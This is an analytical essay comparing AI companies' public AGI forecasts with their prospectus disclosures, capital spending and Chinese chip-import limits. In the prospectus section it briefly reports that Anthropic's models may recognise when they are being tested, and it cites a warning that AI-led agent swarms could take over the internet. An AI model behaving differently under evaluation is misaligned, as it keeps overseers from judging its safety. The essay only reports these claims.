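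In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Nadella said in court that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those had been the only two possible outcomes, the investment would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above 14%, ignoring the wait for the return. The agreement capped Microsoft's returns at the time, so the memo does not show whether its leaders privately imagined a much larger return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella telling the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk". He was also responding to the accusation that Microsoft had profited from a charity.

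Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. That is a hundred times Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. The worries about BERT in Scott's email explain why Microsoft entered the partnership, but they can't explain spending on this scale.

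### What a company risks by exaggerating in a prospectus

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false or misleading prospectus without proving intent to deceive. This makes statements of fact in a prospectus fairly reliable. For example, Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic says it will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it ordered is running.

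In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company that forecasts AGI in a prospectus therefore isn't liable just because the forecast is wrong, but it can be liable if it didn't believe the forecast or if it misled investors by leaving out relevant facts.

The law also makes warnings much safer than promises. Investors can sue a company for hiding a danger that later costs them money, but they have little to complain about if it warns of one that never materialises. Lawyers therefore have good reason to list AGI as a risk even if the company's leaders think it very unlikely.

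SpaceX's 2026 prospectus includes the goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit each year, roughly seven to ten times what Amodei estimated the whole industry was building in 2026. Musk's even larger public prediction covered all companies, so SpaceX was not clearly more cautious with investors than he was in public. But the phrase "as early as 2028" doesn't commit SpaceX to a date. The goal would also create a lot of work for SpaceX's rockets, so the company has a reason to pursue it whatever Musk expects from AGI. SpaceX's large budget for 2027 is for data centres on the ground.

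OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026), and does not plan to list until 2027, according to *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (Hürriyet Daily News). Of the two developers, therefore, only Anthropic has a public filing to compare with its leaders' speeches.

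### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced its own confidential draft prospectus on 1 June. It published the prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. The table compares the filings with what Amodei has said elsewhere.

| Subject | Amodei in interviews and essays | Anthropic's filings |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and perhaps within one to three | Progress could soon accelerate sharply, but no model has crossed the company's threshold for this |
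| Economic effect | Trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030 | AI could change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did |
| Danger | Within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents that takes over the internet | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Slowing down | The industry should improve models more slowly | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, but will not slow down alone |

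The claim about industrialisation, which Reuters found in the draft prospectus, amounts to saying that transformative AI is possible. The company says only that AI "could" have this effect, so a leader who put the chance at 5% could sign the same sentence as one who put it at 90%. Amodei's interviews are more useful here because he gives probabilities, although speaking in an interview carries less legal risk than making a claim in a prospectus.

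Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the warning about human extinction appears alongside the usual ones. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks when they go public. Anthropic's risk section is still long, at 93 of 335 pages (28%), compared with about 38 of 277 pages (14%) for SpaceX. But much of it concerns ordinary matters such as keeping staff and complying with regulations, so its length is weak evidence of the company's views on AGI.

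Anthropic's prospectus suggests to investors that its product could cause human extinction, which few if any companies had done before, according to a Reuters report that Hindustan Times cites. It also says that Anthropic's models may recognise when they are being tested, which limits how well the company can assess their safety. The commentator who writes as thezvi still thinks the company plays down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats the problem of controlling AI as routine engineering. The warning is very unusual for a prospectus, but it is milder than what Amodei said in September. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, he said the internet might have as little as six months before such a swarm became possible.

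The warning doesn't independently confirm what Amodei said in his speeches, though. Once a chief executive has described a danger in public, investors could call a prospectus misleading for leaving it out, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted to include it whether or not they or Amodei's colleagues agreed with him.

The strongest evidence in the filings is Anthropic's statement that, according to its internal assessments, using AI in its own research could very soon sharply accelerate progress. Anthropic added the statement in an amendment, the business site Inc. Russia reports. The company also disclosed that its staff had sometimes noticed jumps in a model's abilities only after they had finished developing it, and it promised to keep people involved in development even if full automation became possible.

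Inc. Russia suggests that such warnings may be partly marketing, and this one would appeal to investors who hope for rapid progress. Amodei used similarly grand language on the day of the listing, calling the arrival of machine intelligence "one of the seminal moments in human history", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). But the amendment refers to assessments that Anthropic would have to produce if investors sued. If its own researchers expected slow progress, the company would be taking a serious legal risk by describing their assessments this way, and it could have warned about AI in general terms instead.

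## Chinese companies and the limits on their chip purchases

American companies can buy as many AI chips as they can pay for and their suppliers can deliver, but Chinese companies also need permission from the American and Chinese governments. Suppose a leader who expects AGI soon wants 500,000 advanced chips and a sceptic wants 50,000, but each may import only 10,000. Both will import 10,000, so an observer can't tell from imports alone which leader expects AGI soon.

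### What Chinese leaders say and what their companies spend

The next table codes three leaders by the same rules as the American ones.

| Company | Leader's statement | Coding | Capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, July 2024: AGI is the goal and may take two, five or ten years | Committed | Not published |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu, September 2025: AGI is certain to come, and superintelligence is the final goal | Committed to the aim, unclear on the date | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), July–September 2026 |
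| Baidu | Robin Li, May 2024: AGI is more than ten years away | Sceptical | About 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion), all of 2024 |

Liang said in the same 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. High-Flyer, the hedge fund Liang runs, which DeepSeek grew out of, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, a year before the US government restricted them. This purchase is the most revealing about his views because no government limited it and ChatGPT had not yet created customer demand. The fund could also use the chips for trading, but Liang later said he had mainly been curious about what AI could do.

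Wu named AGI as Alibaba's main goal in February 2025. Within days, the company announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Its spending has since exceeded that pace. Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to AP's *Alibaba quarterly profit drops 75% as AI investment spending grows* (2026), and the third-quarter figure from The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* brings the six-month total to 118 billion.

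Alibaba now invests far more than Baidu did in 2024, as their leaders' views would predict, but these figures are two years apart. In the year to March 2025, Alibaba's capex was about 9% of its revenue, not much above Baidu's 6% in 2024. Alibaba also has a much larger cloud business to supply.

Alibaba's capex was about a tenth of Amazon's in the third quarter of 2026, but Alibaba is a much smaller company. Its capex over the six months to September was 22% of revenue, within the range of the five American hyperscalers in 2025. The American companies' capex has since risen relative to revenue, and Meta's was more than half its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

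Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent only about $1.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. Tencent's managers told investors that capex for the year would be lower than planned because the company could not get enough AI chips, and that its AI strategy had not changed.

### The argument that China is not pursuing AGI

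In December 2025, the US government said it would let Chinese companies buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip suited to training models, but the Chinese government was slow to accept. In *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested that China may have "realized that GPU's aren't the royal road to AGI". Marcus has long doubted that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He listed protectionism, smuggled chips and fear of hidden back doors as other possible explanations.

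Other writers reach a similar conclusion from China's policies. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts the country's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence, and he wrote in The Wire China that "China does not appear to be racing towards AGI." Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly contrasts China with an America "obsessed" with AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, quotes the American policy analyst Dean Ball, who said in December 2025 that China "doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled".

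These judgements are more plausible for the Chinese government than for Chinese companies, since Liang and Wu both name AGI as their aim. Even for the government, the evidence is mixed. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The believer cites the government's 2017 goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The sceptic replies that the government then focused on narrow uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars. Qian also quotes a Chinese policy text that calls for exploring paths to AGI, but such a statement does not commit anyone to a budget.

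### What Washington and Beijing allowed

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with American export rules. The H200 is almost six times as powerful. Brookings recounts Washington's decisions on the H20, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* covers the H200. Beijing's instructions are less certain, because most became public through anonymous sources. They appear in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), Semafor's *China bans Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025), Invezz's *US approves Nvidia chip sales but China hesitates* (2026), Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* and CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

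| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks sales of the H20 | – |
| July–August 2025 | Agrees to license the H20 | Urges companies to avoid it, above all for government work |
| September 2025 | – | Bans the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips |
| December 2025 | Says it will allow the H200 | Asks companies how many they need |
| January 2026 | Begins case-by-case review of H200 sales, with a 25% tariff | Stops the chips at customs, then agrees to admit several hundred thousand |
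| May 2026 | Has cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each | Gives new guidance, after which the companies hold back |
| July 2026 | – | Offers limited permits for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 chips in all |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of advanced chips in foreign data centres | Still withholds approval for large imports |

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China. It gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If Chinese purchases fall after this, the drop won't show what Chinese company leaders expect from AGI.

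### What the companies wanted

Orders placed before a restriction are better evidence of what companies want than orders placed under it. In the first quarter of 2025, when the US and Chinese governments still allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent and others ordered at least $16 billion worth, according to The Hans India's *Nvidia H20 Chips*. Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong in the whole previous fiscal year was $17.1 billion.

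But Shilov points out in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* that the buyers expected a new American rule to cut them off in May. $16 billion would pay for about 11 months of purchases at the previous year's pace. Companies that bought a year's supply early would have ordered about this much even if their view of AI had not changed.

The gap between what companies wanted and what they got was wider for the H200. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted to place large orders as soon as Washington allowed them, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). By November 2026, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, CNA reports. It is unclear how many of those had buyers. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion in sales of this chip family to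 China in the quarter to October. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so Nvidia cannot have sold most of the stockpile in that quarter.

Prices on the unofficial market are stronger evidence of demand. In late October 2026, mainland sellers were asking over 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, triple the price of the previous autumn, according to CNA. Scarcity drove up the price, but sustaining it also requires buyers willing to pay that much.

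Chip orders can overstate demand when buyers expect to receive only part of what they request. In 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. One source said that Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5–10% of what they requested. A company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to order a million. If all three companies reasoned this way, their real demand could have been as low as $1.8–3.5 billion. They also wanted the cards mainly to run finished models, which a company with many users would do even if its leaders were sceptical about AGI.

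### Why Beijing might refuse chips it needs

The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the government had signalled it would make companies keep using Huawei's chips and let them fill the gaps with foreign chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), one proposal would have required companies to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to their H200s.

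This policy may still be some evidence of when the Chinese government expects AGI. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. A government that expected AGI by 2028 would lose a lot by refusing them. If it expected AGI in 2035, it would lose little, because the imported chips would be obsolete by then, and it would gain a domestic chip industry.

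But Washington never offered nearly that many. Ten companies could have bought 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total. Beijing also made its exception for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and wanted companies to run their models on domestic chips. A government that took frontier research seriously but also wanted to support Huawei might make the same choice. Beijing's restrictions are therefore only modest evidence that it doesn't expect AGI within two or three years.

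Officials also worried that American chips might contain location tracking or a "remote switch", which Nvidia denies, according to The Week's *‘Don’t want leftover chips’*. The H200 added to this worry because the chips had to pass through the United States on the way to China so that Washington could collect its 25%. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a related fear in Chinese commentary that buying the H200 would make the country dependent on America again. Washington had blocked the H20 only weeks after Chinese companies ordered $16 billion worth. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 has more reason than a sceptic to fear losing their chip supply the year before.

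Import figures also exclude the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Companies use the foreign sites to train models, which the November rule is meant to prevent, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical traces in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Nvidia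 chips.

Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba's free cash flow was −34.5 billion yuan (−$5.1 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and it sold $10 billion of shares in August to pay for computing. Chinese developers mostly offer their models free or very cheaply, so their users pay for less of the research, according to Mint's *Alibaba’s profit dives 75% after amping up AI spending, shares fell 3%*. Wu has said he will put AI growth ahead of short-term profit, but his finance chief wants free cash flow to turn positive, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*.

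### The cost of misreading a rival

Governments may act on what they infer from a rival's purchases. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and might be justified only against a rival who is certain to race. On that view, a country deciding whether to race needs to work out what its rival intends. They describe the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the rival's intentions would not matter. They add that a country can provoke its rival into racing by racing itself.

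The next table gives invented payoffs for a country in a situation like this.

| The country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these payoffs, holding back is better if the rival is less than 50% likely to be racing. Suppose officials start at 40% and see the rival place a huge chip order. If they think a racing rival is twice as likely to place such an order as one that is holding back, their estimate rises to 57% and they race. But if the order is mostly for running chatbots and a racing rival is only 1.2 times as likely to place it, their estimate should rise only to 44%, and they should hold back. By racing mistakenly, they lose one point, or two if the rival starts racing in response.

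Officials can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose they start with a 60% estimate that the rival is racing, then see that it imports few chips. If they think a racing rival is half as likely as a non-racing one to import so few, their estimate falls to 43% and they hold back. But if quotas keep imports low whatever the rival intends, the estimate should stay at 60%. If the rival is racing, holding back leaves them with zero instead of one.

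Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite importing few chips, so their small imports don't indicate a lack of ambition. Alibaba described a model it previewed in July 2026 as second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the Chinese models released early that year within a few percent of the leading American ones.

If governments mistake ordinary chip purchases for a race and restrict them, China could retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after the November rule, and China controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers and arms manufacturers need. It has extended its suspension of curbs on those exports for now.
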